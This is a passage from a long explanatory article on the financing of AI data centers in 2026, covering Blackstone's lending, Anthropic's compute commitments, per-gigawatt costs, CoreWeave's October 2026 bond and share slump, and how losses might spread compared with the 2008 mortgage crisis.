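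Gray also argues that supply can't catch up quickly. In July, New York State paused permits for new large data centers for one year. Texas Governor Greg Abbott paused two projects while the state reviewed their effects on water and energy. Power plants for data centers also need turbines, which are in short supply. In May, Gray told clients that limits on supply made building too little a bigger risk than building too much, and that finished data centers would be "incredibly valuable," according to a transcript from Blackstone (2026).

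This helps owners of finished buildings, because competitors can't easily open nearby. But a developer that has borrowed to buy land may run out of money while waiting for a permit. The political limits are fairly small so far. New York's moratorium lasts one year, and builders can go to other states, though they would need turbines there too.

Shortages also encourage people to add supply. In August, Blackstone and five other financial groups joined Nvidia in a partnership to raise $500 billion, The Brussels Times reported. If that money pays for more computing, it will shrink the shortage that Gray counts on while many of the loans are still outstanding.

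### Griffin's and Davis's objections

Ken Griffin, founder of the hedge fund Citadel, said on October 20 that investors were "almost certainly" in an AI bubble. His main complaint was that American companies had been "very uneven" in getting value from AI, according to TechSpot's *Citadel's Ken Griffin says investors are "almost certainly" in an AI bubble* (2026). 华尔街见闻's *“对冲基金界乔丹”* (2026) reports that many of these companies were reviewing what they paid Anthropic and OpenAI and asking whether they had become more productive.

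Gray answered two days later with his argument about supply and demand, which doesn't fully address Griffin's complaint. A shortage shows that customers want more computing at today's price, but not that they will still want it after their finance departments have spent a year checking the results. Companies often pay for a new technology before they know what it is worth to them, partly because they fear falling behind.

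But Griffin isn't predicting that AI will fail. He called it "garbage" in January but was much more optimistic by October, when he predicted a "golden era for entrepreneurs." He argues that economic transformations usually come with bubbles, and that the surviving companies lead their markets for decades. Gray accepts that some AI companies will fail and some valuations will prove too high. But he expects neoclouds to overcome their trouble raising money, according to 凤凰网's *手握2000亿数据中心的男人硬刚泡沫论* (2026).

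In December 2025, Alex Davis, who runs the investment firm Disruptive, told his investors to expect a "significant financing crisis" in speculative data centers as soon as 2027 or 2028, Fortune reported. Davis had just profited greatly from the AI boom. Disruptive had backed the chip startup Groq, and Nvidia had agreed to license Groq's assets in a deal that Davis valued at about $20 billion.

Davis doesn't expect demand for AI to disappear, but he thinks hyperscalers will own their data centers and landlords with short-term loans will be left without tenants when the loans fall due. Jim Chanos, an investor known for betting against companies, makes a similar case against neoclouds. He thinks housing chips is becoming a commodity business and the profits will go to whoever sells what the chips produce.

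So far, hyperscalers have kept renting, and they have committed to more future rent than ever. Blackstone's *Pattern Recognition* (2026) projected in August that the firm would lease a record seven gigawatts during the year, about 3.5 times as much as in 2025. This is evidence against Davis's reasoning, but not yet against the date he gave, because many of the loans don't fall due until 2027 or later.

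Gray and Davis also seem to be talking about different landlords. Blackstone says it signs tenants before it builds, so most of its data centers could stay full during a crisis among landlords who build first. Such a crisis would still make refinancing harder for everyone.

### What a gigawatt has to earn

We can roughly estimate how much customers have to pay from Gray's figures. In a recording published by Blackstone, he forecast that the firm would sign leases for six gigawatts of data centers in 2026. He said the buildings would cost about $100 billion and the hyperscalers renting them would add "probably $200 billion of chips." That is $50 billion per gigawatt, with $16.7 billion for buildings and $33.3 billion for chips. The $35 billion deal for Anthropic's TPUs in June suggests a similar price for chips, since it paid for a little over one gigawatt.

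Suppose the buildings last 20 years, the chips last five, and the money costs 7% a year. The yearly cost of one gigawatt is then:

- $0.8 billion for the buildings ($16.7 billion over 20 years)
- $6.7 billion for the chips ($33.3 billion over five years)
- $3.5 billion in interest (7% of $50 billion)

The total is about $11 billion a year, not counting power and staff. This is a little high for the later years because it includes interest on the full $50 billion even after the owner has repaid some of it. With equal yearly payments, as on a home mortgage, the cost would be about $9.7 billion a year.

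The life of the chips matters much more than the interest rate, as the next table shows.

| Life of the chips | Yearly cost per gigawatt at 7% interest | Yearly cost per gigawatt at 9% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $15.4 billion | $16.4 billion |
| 5 years | $11.0 billion | $12.0 billion |
| 6 years | $9.9 billion | $10.9 billion |

Electricity adds surprisingly little. A gigawatt running all year at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $0.6 billion.

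Prices per gigawatt are hard to find, but one large contract gives a good idea of them. In 2025, OpenAI agreed to pay Oracle about $300 billion over roughly five years for 4.5 gigawatts of computing, or about $13.3 billion a year per gigawatt. Of that, $11 billion would go to buildings, chips and interest and $0.6 billion to electricity, leaving $1.7 billion for staff, repairs, taxes and profit. If the chips had to be replaced after three years, the contract would lose $2.7 billion a year per gigawatt.

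Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, for computing at its Colossus sites, according to the investment firm inter.capital. That would cover the cost of about 1.3 gigawatts, including electricity, by the estimate above. The contract runs to May 2029, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice, so a lender could count on only about $3.75 billion of the roughly $45 billion that Anthropic may pay over the full term.

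These prices leave a profit, but a large price cut would eliminate it. If the price of computing fell 20%, the Oracle contract would bring in $10.6 billion per gigawatt, about $1 billion less than the cost. Lenders wouldn't necessarily lose money, since owners take the first losses, but new data centers would be hard to justify.

Lenders who financed the buildings are much safer than this suggests. They need only about $2 billion of the $11 billion each year to pay the interest on $16.7 billion and repay it over 20 years. Revenue from the computing could fall by half and still be nearly three times that. In Blackstone's six gigawatts of data centers, the hyperscalers buy the chips themselves, so most of the loss would fall on their shareholders. A neocloud that borrowed for both the buildings and the chips needs nearly the whole $11 billion to cover its debt payments.

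### Who is paying for the computing?

At $11 billion per gigawatt, the six gigawatts Blackstone leased out in a single year would alone need about $66 billion a year. Anthropic, one of the world's two leading AI developers, had sales of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion at a yearly rate. If Anthropic were the only customer, those leases would use up nearly all its revenue.

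Hyperscalers rent computing to many kinds of business and use a lot of it for their own products. Their cloud sales were growing fast at the end of 2025, when Google's rose 48% from a year earlier, Microsoft's Azure 39% and Amazon's 24%. They also had backlogs of signed contracts for services they hadn't yet provided, worth $625 billion at Microsoft and $523 billion at Oracle.

However, the value of a backlog depends on whether customers can pay, and OpenAI accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's. OpenAI's $300 billion contract with Oracle would make up more than half of Oracle's backlog. Together these commitments come to about $580 billion, while OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put its revenue at a little over $20 billion a year at the time. OpenAI could meet them only by growing many times larger or raising much more money.

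In the first half of 2025, OpenAI had an operating loss of about $7.8 billion on revenue of $4.3 billion. Those figures are old for an industry where a company can grow more than tenfold in a year, but they show how far OpenAI was from covering its costs when it was signing the contracts.

Anthropic's finances are much better known because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. The company had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Sales had been only $1.4 billion a year earlier.

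The loss is less worrying than it looks. It included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic had an operating margin of 15% excluding those charges and stock-based pay. That is fairly strong evidence, at least at Anthropic, against the idea that investors are paying for most of the demand by letting AI companies sell below cost.

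Demand is also broad. Rijo found that about 250 customers had each spent more than $10 million in a year, and more than 11,900 had spent at least $100,000. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. These figures support Gray's claim about his own companies and suggest that Griffin's doubters are a minority for now.

Anthropic also spent $5 billion in the quarter on computing it rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than computing under its long contracts. Customers pay this premium only when supply is tight, as Gray says it is. But Anthropic plans to replace the expensive computing with cheaper long-term capacity. A neocloud that borrowed based on those high prices could then lose its best customer while demand for AI is still rising.

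### Can Anthropic keep its promises?

Anthropic has committed about $895 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) shows when the money is due.

| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $70 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion | $116 billion |
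| 2031 to 2045 | $447.9 billion | $30 billion |

The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

The bill for the first year is slightly more than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter sales. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic spent a little over half of its revenue on computing and infrastructure. To keep that share at half, it would need sales of about $140 billion in the year to September 2027, which would require growth of about 31% each quarter. Sales grew 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second.

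That seems achievable, though Anthropic told investors, "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all." If growth stopped, the company would still have money for a while. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. It then raised a record $81.3 billion in its share sale, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Together, these sums are more than three times the first year's bill.

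Lenders who expect Anthropic to pay them over the next year or two have good reason for confidence. The harder years are 2028 to 2030, when the average bill is two-thirds higher. By then Anthropic will need much larger sales or more money from investors. Investors will be more willing to provide it if sales are growing, so in a slump Anthropic could lose both sales and investment at once.

Many of the companies around Anthropic also depend on the same few promises. Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google's cloud alone. Hepp points out in Chicago Booth that one computing contract can be a backlog to the provider, evidence of future income to a lender and a purchase commitment to the customer. An investor who sees strong backlogs at a cloud company, a well-leased data center and a growing chipmaker may be looking at one AI developer's promise three times.

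Davis worries about "roundtrip" investments, in which a supplier puts money into a customer that then buys from it. Google and Amazon, for example, own shares in Anthropic and sell it computing. People do use the computing, but part of the money that pays for it came from the seller. As with Broadcom's loan to Anthropic, trouble at the supplier could leave the customer short of money.

### What could cut demand

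Cheaper models are the most immediate threat to the AI developers. In July 2026 a Chinese laboratory released a free model that came close to the leading American ones. Nolan reported that Anthropic lost about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters to price cuts and contractual discounts. Its sales still rose $5.4 billion, so the cuts and discounts reduced its growth by only about a tenth. But a larger price gap could persuade many more customers to switch.

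Free models still need chips to run on. If a company switches from Claude to a free model, it may rent the same amount of computing from someone else. A data center that can lease to any tenant can withstand that quite well, but a lender who relies on Anthropic's rent can't. Cheap models are therefore a bigger danger to Blackstone's junior loan on Anthropic's chips than to its data centers.

More efficient software could reduce the need for computing, but Blackstone argued in June 2025 that the efficiency gains of the Chinese developer DeepSeek were increasing demand, because people find more uses for AI when it gets cheaper. This has happened with many other technologies, and AI use has grown greatly since then.

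But lenders are repaid from revenue, which doesn't always rise with use. If software lets the same chips do twice as much work and the price of each task falls by half, customers must double their use to keep the data center's income the same. If they increase it by only 60%, income falls by 20%, which would turn the Oracle contract's profit into a loss.

Regulation could hurt or help the owners of existing data centers. A proposal in Congress in July would let the government shut down the most powerful models, which could cut demand for computing very quickly. New York's moratorium helps those owners by restricting supply. Gray talks mostly about limits on supply, but the same public opposition to AI could produce both kinds of rule.

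### The technology can succeed and its first lenders still lose

Gray likes to contrast AI with the telecom bust of 2000 to 2002, and he is right about the most important difference. Most of the new fiber-optic cable went unused during the boom, while AI developers are paying extra to get chips sooner.

Yet people in telecom also believed that demand was growing faster than supply. Executives claimed that internet traffic was doubling about every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. Engineers also learned to send many colors of light through one strand of fiber, so each cable could carry far more traffic. Prices collapsed even though people used the internet more every year.

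Many of the networks had paying customers, but a lot of those customers were internet startups and young phone companies that depended on investors' money. Equipment makers such as Lucent had lent some of them billions to buy equipment. When investors stopped providing money, the customers stopped paying. OpenAI and Anthropic are far larger businesses than those startups were, and the hyperscalers are stronger still, but the AI developers also need new money.

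Global Crossing shows what happened to the lenders. It built an undersea fiber-optic network between continents and went bankrupt in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. A Singapore company then bought 61.5% of the reorganized business for $250 million. The network kept working and internet traffic kept growing. In 2011 another telecom company, Level 3, bought Global Crossing for about $3 billion, including its debts.

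People who predicted in 1999 that the internet would need such a network were right. Global Crossing's lenders lost money because demand grew too late, and prices were too low, for the company to repay its debt. The new owners could run a viable business with the same cables because they had paid so little for them. Hepp likewise distinguishes the success of a technology from the success of an investment in it.

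The chips in an AI data center would make timing even more important than it was for fiber, which could sit unused in the ground for years until somebody needed it. If demand for AI fell behind for three years and then recovered strongly, new users would take up the buildings and power connections, but most of the chips would be out of date, and the lenders who financed them would gain little from the recovery.

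## What happened when investors lost confidence in CoreWeave?

CoreWeave's shares lost more than 40% of their value in October 2026, and its bonds fell to prices that usually signal distress. The sharpest one-day drop came during the Disrupt conference, where Khaira dismissed the comparison with 2008. Yet by mid-November CoreWeave was discussing a new loan at about half the yield on its bonds. The rate was lower because CoreWeave was offering the lenders a claim on its customers' payments.

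### Blackstone's early loans

CoreWeave began in 2017 as a cryptocurrency miner. Its founders, commodity traders, bought GPUs to mine ether and later rented the chips to other companies. Ether mining ended in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out and made the same chips scarce. CoreWeave's revenue that year was $16 million.

So when Schwarzman, Khaira and other executives met in early 2023 for the debate that The Information describes, over whether to give CoreWeave billions, they had almost no business record to go on. They could judge the chips and the customers, and Blackstone's loans relied on both. These were CoreWeave's main borrowings through July 2025, according to its filings:

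| Date | Borrowing | Size | Interest at the start | Collateral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Loan led by Magnetar and Blackstone | $2.3 billion | About 15% | GPUs and customer contracts |
| May 2024 | Loan led by Blackstone and Magnetar | $7.6 billion | About 11% | GPUs and customer contracts |
| May 2025 | Bonds due in 2030 | $2 billion | 9.25% | None |
| July 2025 | Bonds due in 2031 | $2.6 billion | 9% | None |
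| July 2025 | Loan led by banks | $2.6 billion | About 8% | GPUs and a contract with OpenAI |

The terms of the 2023 loan were harsh. A full year's interest on $2.3 billion at 15% would be $345 million, more than CoreWeave's 2023 revenue of $229 million. CoreWeave could accept such terms because it drew the money in stages, as it bought chips for customers who had already signed contracts. Two years later, lenders charged it little more than half the interest rate for a similar loan.

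SPVs owe the three loans, own the chips and receive the customers' payments. The parent company owes the bonds, so the bondholders depend on whatever the SPVs have left after paying their lenders. The alarming yields in October 2026 were on bonds like these, not on loans like Blackstone's.

A private lender can also settle problems privately. CoreWeave broke some terms of the 2024 loan without missing a payment, and the lenders waived the breaches. Outsiders learned of this only from the prospectus for CoreWeave's stock market listing in March 2025.

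In October 2026 Blackstone was still among CoreWeave's most significant lenders, according to VCCircle. But CoreWeave repays its chip loans in installments, so Blackstone had probably recovered much of the money it lent in 2023.

### Rising revenue and rising losses

| Period | Revenue | Net loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $229 million | $594 million |
| 2024 | $1.9 billion | $863 million |
| 2025 | $5.1 billion | $1.2 billion |
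| First half of 2026 | $4.6 billion | $1.4 billion |

The 2026 figures come from Edwards (2026), *CoreWeave investor explains how the loss-making AI ‘neocloud’ provider will claw its…*. He gives them for the second quarter alone, but they must cover the first half of the year, because third-quarter revenue was only $3.66 billion, even after rising by more than $1 billion from the second quarter.

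At the end of June, CoreWeave had $35.6 billion of debt and another $16.3 billion of lease liabilities. News reports in October that put its debt at $50 billion or more apparently included both.

Customers had signed contracts for $103.7 billion of future computing. CoreWeave expected to earn 41% of that, or about $42.5 billion, by the end of 2028. But three customers supplied 72% of its second-quarter revenue. Edwards names Microsoft and OpenAI as major customers. Microsoft is one of the safest borrowers in the world, but OpenAI is a much greater credit risk because it still depends on investors for funding.

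Nvidia's $6.3 billion promise to buy unsold capacity through early 2032 gives CoreWeave some protection against losing customers. Nvidia supplies CoreWeave's chips and owns some of its shares, so it has reasons to keep the company in business.

Unlike Broadcom's promise to Anthropic's lenders, Nvidia's promise is small relative to the company's size, and Nvidia could probably pay even in a slump. But it is also small relative to CoreWeave's business. Spread evenly over the period, $6.3 billion is a little under $1 billion a year, about what CoreWeave earned every 24 days in the third quarter of 2026. That could make up for a few empty buildings, but not for losing Microsoft or OpenAI as a customer.

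### October 2026, day by day

Borrowing was getting more expensive before investors lost confidence in CoreWeave. On October 6, Zitron wrote that the US government was paying more than 5.3% to borrow for ten years, which raised the starting point for everyone else's interest rates. He also noted that $18 billion of debt tied to Oracle data centers was trading at 84 cents on the dollar.

CoreWeave's shares dropped 7% on October 8. Nebius, another neocloud, fell 6% and Oracle fell 5%, while cloud software companies barely moved (Moadel, 2026, *CoreWeave Sinks 7% as Financed AI Buildout Names Sell Off*). Investors seemed to be selling the companies that had borrowed to build rather than everything connected with AI.

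CoreWeave's bonds began to slide on Tuesday, October 13, the first day of Disrupt. On Wednesday its shares fell about 15.5%, their worst day since February, and its bond yields passed 15%. Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, found the immediate cause hard to identify. Several things had happened at about the same time:

- New figures showed higher inflation than investors expected, and government bond yields jumped.
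- Firmus, Blackstone's Australian borrower, had delayed its stock market listing.
- The investor Chamath Palihapitiya posted a chart of CoreWeave's bond yield and asked whether AI was creating a private credit bubble.
- The Financial Times published an interview in which Brannin McBee, a CoreWeave co-founder, said he wanted to borrow more from insurers, whose access to capital he called "unlimited."

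Government bond yields fell back by the evening, apparently because nervous investors were moving into safer assets, but CoreWeave's shares didn't recover. By then people were selling because of AI debt, so inflation can't explain the whole fall. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff in a memo that markets sometimes misunderstand new kinds of technology companies.

On Thursday the yield on bonds CoreWeave had sold only in April passed 16%, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026). As with the Hyperion bonds, a higher yield meant a lower price. A bond that pays 9% a year and has four and a half years left is worth about $78 per $100 at a 16% yield. An investor who had paid full price would be down about 22%, even though CoreWeave hadn't missed a payment.

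Investors can also insure against a default with a contract called a credit default swap. Insuring $10 million of CoreWeave's debt now cost about $1 million a year. BNN Bloomberg reported that this price implied a nearly 63% chance that CoreWeave would default within five years, up from about 30% a year earlier.

That percentage is uncertain because it depends on how much lenders would lose in a default. The simplest formula gives about 63% if they would lose half their money, but 57% if they would lose 60%, which is a more common assumption. Sellers of insurance also charge extra for taking the risk, so they probably expected a lower chance of default. Still, a doubling in one year is a serious warning about the parent company's debt.

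The selling spread well beyond neoclouds. An index of American chip stocks fell for six straight trading days through Wednesday, and the companies in it lost more than $1.6 trillion in market value, according to BNN Bloomberg. On Friday morning CoreWeave fell another 6.8%, to about $65 a share. DigitalOcean, IREN and Applied Digital, which also rent out computing power or data centers, each fell 5% to 7%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave Leads a Broad Sell-Off in Compute and Data-Center Stocks* (2026).

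CoreWeave's shares fell 25.2% over that week. Other AI stocks recovered on Monday, October 19, but CoreWeave did not. After Goldman Sachs raised its rating of the shares, they rose more than 7% during the day but ended 0.4% lower, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Fall 0.4% as Nasdaq Climbs After AI Selloff* (2026). They fell another 3.55% on October 22, the day Gray defended the company on television.

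Shareholders had lost a great deal, but those who bought at the $40 initial public offering price in March 2025 were still ahead at Friday's price. Nvidia, which invested $2 billion at $87.20 a share in January 2026, was down about a quarter.

### Does CoreWeave have a bad business or a funding problem?

Critics point first to CoreWeave's spending. The company planned to put $35 billion to $39 billion into chips and data centers in 2026, on revenue of about $13 billion. Spending nearly three times its revenue would require outside money. John Atkins, who covers corporate bonds at the research firm PitchBook, told Phillips and Peck that investors were worried about "speculative borrowing that will need to be refinanced at punishingly high rates."

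CoreWeave also can't easily stop building, because it has promised computing to customers and rent to landlords. If it built less to save money, it would lose the revenue it needs to pay interest, and customers whose computing arrived late might have grounds to leave.

On the day of the worst fall, the research firm Gartner predicted that 80% of neoclouds would no longer be independent companies by 2030, because their revenue wouldn't cover their costs. A neocloud could lose its independence without defaulting, though. If a larger company bought it and took over its debts, the lenders might end up with a safer borrower.

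Evan Schlossman of Neostellar Capital, an investment fund that owns CoreWeave shares, told Edwards the critics were wrong. CoreWeave's customers, whom he called extremely creditworthy, had signed take-or-pay contracts worth about twice as much as CoreWeave's debt and leases combined. Neostellar would gain if other investors agreed with him, though it had sold 40% of its stake in 2025.

His argument works better for some of CoreWeave's debts than for others. When an SPV buys chips for Microsoft and Microsoft's payments repay the loan, the lender needs CoreWeave to deliver working computers on time, but doesn't need the company as a whole to make a profit. Schlossman accepted that Microsoft might get out of a contract through force majeure, a clause that excuses a company when events beyond its control keep it from meeting its obligations. Oracle had invoked such a clause in September over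 a data center in New Mexico that it feared would open late.

The total value of the contracts also doesn't show how much money will be left for lenders. CoreWeave must first pay for electricity, staff and rent, and it still has to buy many of the chips it needs to fulfil the contracts. If a $10 billion contract is for computers that don't exist yet, CoreWeave has to borrow money before the contract brings in revenue.

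Gray also thought the business was sound but hard to fund, EconoTimes reported, and he gave reasons that matter more to a lender. He said the price of computing was up 50%, old chips were holding their value better than expected, and neoclouds had leased data centers at rents that were now below the market.

These facts would help a lender to CoreWeave even if CoreWeave failed, because another company could take over the cheap leases and rent out the chips at the new prices. They help CoreWeave less in the short run, because most of its computing is already under contract, presumably at older and lower prices. It gains only as those contracts end or it signs new ones.

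The bonds in the table have fixed rates and don't fall due until 2030 and 2031, so October's 16% yield made only new borrowing more expensive. That supports Gray's view that the immediate problem was funding. But the critics are right that CoreWeave can't treat funding as a temporary problem, because its growth depends on raising more money every few months.

### How CoreWeave paid for the next data centers

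CoreWeave's results on November 10 calmed investors somewhat. Its shares rose more than 7% in after-hours trading, according to the Austrian report *CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich* (trend.at, 2026). *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) gives the main figures.

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.37 billion | $3.66 billion |
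| Interest costs | $310 million | $846 million |
| Net loss | $110 million | $709 million |

Customers still wanted CoreWeave's computing in the quarter that ended on September 30. Its contracts for future work grew to $132.5 billion, which implies that customers signed about $32 billion of new ones that quarter. These figures predate the October slump, so they can't show whether it made anyone reluctant to sign.

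CoreWeave earned $207 million before interest and tax, about a quarter of what it needed for interest. It generated more cash than that, because its costs include depreciation on chips it has already bought. But it also has to pay loan installments in cash, and these figures don't count those as a cost. Its debt had grown by about $11 billion in three months, to about $46.9 billion.

CoreWeave changed how it planned to raise money. Nitin Agrawal, the finance chief, said the parent company wouldn't issue more unsecured debt through 2027 "at current yields." He projected less than $5 billion of new parent-level debt in that period, so he hadn't ruled it out entirely. CoreWeave had three other sources to draw on:

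- **Customers.** It expected about $9 billion of prepayments and deposits over the next three months.
- **Secured lenders.** It planned a loan tied to customer contracts, with an investment-grade rating. Early talks pointed to a yield of 7% to 7.5%.
- **Shareholders.** It had set up a program to sell up to 35 million new shares, which would raise about $2.3 billion at $65 each.

The secured loan would be much cheaper than bonds. Annual interest on $5 billion would be about $360 million at the loan's 7.25%, compared with $800 million at the bonds' 16%. The planned yield was also about half of what Blackstone and Magnetar had charged in 2023, although the government's borrowing costs had risen since then. Lenders evidently still had confidence in CoreWeave's chips and customers, even if they distrusted the parent company.

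Part of this saving comes from shifting risk to the bondholders. When CoreWeave pledges a contract to a new lender, the contract's payments reach the bondholders only after that lender has received its share. If CoreWeave failed after a year of such borrowing, the secured lenders might do well while the bondholders could get very little.

Prepayments move some of the risk to customers. A customer who pays $1 billion in advance has in effect lent CoreWeave the money and expects repayment in computing. If CoreWeave went bankrupt before providing it, the customer might have to wait with the other creditors to be repaid. Customers accept this risk when they need the computing badly, which fits Gray's account of a shortage.

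CoreWeave also raised its spending plan for the year to between $37 billion and $39 billion. The $9 billion from customers would cover about a quarter of that, so even after the October slump the company still relied heavily on lenders to expand.

### Who lost money?

Shareholders lost the most. Bondholders had paper losses, which became real for anyone who sold at October's prices. The same goes for the Oracle data center debt. At 84 cents on the dollar, $18 billion of loans is worth about $2.9 billion less than the amount owed, although the borrower may still repay in full.

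A secured lender like Blackstone can ignore market prices as long as it doesn't sell its loans and CoreWeave's customers keep paying. CoreWeave still expected large customer prepayments after the October slump and was arranging a new loan, so the slump provided little evidence of how well the collateral would protect Blackstone.

Banks are more exposed to a fall in prices than this suggests, because they often make a large loan intending to sell most of it to investors. If the loan's price drops to 84 cents on the dollar before they can sell, they must either lose $16 on every $100 or keep a loan they didn't want. A bank that keeps too many of these loans has less room to lend to others, which is one way trouble at data centers could reach unrelated businesses.

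Stock investors didn't seem to expect that in October. When CoreWeave fell 6.8% on the morning of October 16, Citigroup rose 2.4%, one of the market's biggest gains. Ten days later, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley agreed to arrange about $43.5 billion of senior debt for Anthropic's chips. Banks under serious strain would be unlikely to take on such a deal, but these are three of the strongest, and other banks that lend to data centers may not be in the same condition.

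Hyperscalers could still borrow too, and the $50 billion week of data center borrowing came soon after CoreWeave's slump. In 2008, by contrast, even sound companies struggled to borrow for a few weeks. The difference supports Khaira, but the shock was fairly mild, since CoreWeave had lost investors' confidence without going bankrupt.

### Blackstone's own data centers had to pay more

In November 2026 QTS tried to raise about $800 million from private investors and settled for about $300 million, according to The Business Times' *Blackstone’s QTS is cutting AI debt sale by more than half* (2026). QTS is a far stronger borrower than CoreWeave, with long leases to some of the safest tenants in the business. Its earlier sales show how much the price of its debt had changed:

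| Date | QTS debt | Price |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Seven-year private notes | 1.6 points above government bonds |
| April 2026 | Public bond | 1.375 points above government bonds |
| August 2026 | Five-year bond | 7.228% in total |
| November 2026 | Seven-year private notes | 2.45 points above benchmark rates |

The first figure comes from New Project Media's *QTS nets USD 1.7bn private placement with four banks* and the second from Treasury & Risk (2026). The fairest comparison is between the two sets of seven-year notes, whose credit spread widened by 0.85 percentage points in a year. The other two deals are a rougher guide because they had different terms and depended on particular buildings.

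The August bond shows that investors would still buy plenty of QTS debt if it paid enough. It raised $3.9 billion for a Georgia data center linked to Microsoft, and investors offered about $23 billion, 鲍 reported in *科技基建融资代价高昂，黑石QTS以垃圾债利率发行投资级债券，认购达六倍*. Such heavy demand would normally let a borrower lower the rate a lot, but QTS lowered it by only 0.4 points and still paid a rate closer to that of junk bonds.

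In November Blackstone refused to pay much more. Some investors thought the offered yield was too low, while others could take on only a limited amount more because they had already bought so much QTS debt. Blackstone might have sold the full amount by raising the yield. But it borrows constantly through many companies, The Business Times reported, and a higher yield at QTS would have given investors a reason to demand higher yields from its other companies.

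That choice makes financial sense because an extra half point would cost only $4 million a year on $800 million, but $250 million a year if it spread to $50 billion of other debt. Wider spreads, which Gray had called a possible opportunity three weeks earlier, worked against Blackstone at QTS.

QTS could refuse the investors' price because it wanted the money to repay an existing five-year bank loan, which can stay in place. A developer whose loan was about to come due would have had to accept that price or find cash elsewhere.

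The smaller deal also left more of the debt with banks. Life insurers and asset managers are the usual buyers of private notes, and QTS had hoped they would lend enough to pay off its bank debt. They bought only $100 million of notes, and the other $200 million was to come from a new five-year bank loan.

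## Could losses on AI debt spread as mortgage losses did in 2008?

Losses on AI debt would probably spread more slowly than mortgage losses did. The funds and insurers that would lose first rely less on borrowed money than the investment banks of 2008 did, and few of the people who gave them money can demand it back overnight. But the losses could reach banks and ordinary businesses, and a crash in AI share prices might do more damage than defaults on the debt.

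### How mortgage losses became a banking crisis

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up in 2009, described in its 2011 report how several weaknesses in the financial system made each other worse. Mortgage lenders sold their loans to investment banks, which pooled thousands of them and sold rights to the homeowners' payments in senior and junior layers. The junior layers were hard to sell, so the banks bundled them into new securities called collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which they also split into layers.

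Rating agencies gave most of the new layers their top rating, triple-A, because they assumed homeowners in different places wouldn't all default at once. From 2000 to 2007, Moody's gave that rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities. Then house prices fell across the country. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

Banks had kept many of these securities and had little capital, which is the owners' money that absorbs losses before lenders lose anything. Bear Stearns, one of the five big American investment banks, ended 2007 with $11.8 billion of capital and $383.6 billion of liabilities. A 3% fall in the value of its assets would have used up that capital.

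Bear Stearns was also borrowing as much as $70 billion overnight. Much of this was repo, a bond-backed loan that the borrower often has to renew every day. A nervous lender can refuse to renew it. In March 2008, Bear's cash reserves fell from about $18 billion to $2 billion in four days, and JPMorgan Chase bought the bank with help from the Federal Reserve.

Guarantees made the crisis worse. The insurance company AIG had promised to cover losses on $79 billion of mortgage-related CDOs without setting money aside. When the securities lost value, the banks it had insured demanded cash that AIG didn't have, and the government eventually committed more than $180 billion to save the company. Citigroup had promised to buy back $25 billion of CDO debt if other investors stopped wanting it, and in late 2007 it had to take that debt onto its own books.

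The mortgage losses affected companies with no connection to mortgages after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. A money market fund that held $785 million of Lehman's debt could no longer pay its investors in full. Investors then pulled their money out of similar funds, which had been lending to ordinary businesses to cover daily expenses.

Thin capital also forces banks to sell assets after a loss. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets and $3.33 of capital, so its assets are 30 times its capital. After a 1% loss, it has $99 of assets and $2.33 of capital. To get back to a ratio of 30, it has to sell $29 of assets, which leaves it with $70. The sales push prices down, which causes losses at other banks and forces them to sell too.

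| Holder | Assets per $1 of capital | Fall in value that uses up the capital | Sales after a 1% loss, per $100 of assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment bank, 2008 | $30 | 3.3% | $29 |
| Bank, 2026 | $10 | 10% | $9 |
| Lending fund at its legal limit | $3 | 33% | $2 |
| Lending fund with equal debt and capital | $2 | 50% | $1 |

Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo, gave the ratios behind this table in the Council on Foreign Relations discussion. The lending funds he meant are business development companies (BDCs), American funds that lend to companies and often sell their shares to individuals. Slok put their leverage at between one and two. The law limits it to two dollars of debt per dollar of capital, so a BDC's assets can be up to three times its capital.

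### AI debt beside the mortgages

| Feature | Mortgages in 2008 | AI debt in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | Millions of households, many with weak credit | Far fewer companies, from Microsoft to neoclouds |
| Collateral | Houses, which last for decades | Buildings that last, and chips that soon lose value |
| Leverage of the holders | Assets more than 30 times capital at investment banks | About 10 times at banks, at most 3 times at BDCs |
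| How quickly funding can leave | Overnight | After years at most insurers, and each quarter within limits at funds for individuals |
| Guarantees | AIG and bond insurers, with small reserves | Hyperscalers and chip suppliers, with large profits that partly depend on AI |
| Transparency | Securities too complex for most buyers to check | Private loans, SPVs and leases that outsiders can't see |

The chips that back AI debt are worse collateral than the houses that backed mortgages in 2008. A bank that seized a house in 2009 could wait for the market to recover, but if a lender seized chips and waited three years, they might be worth little.

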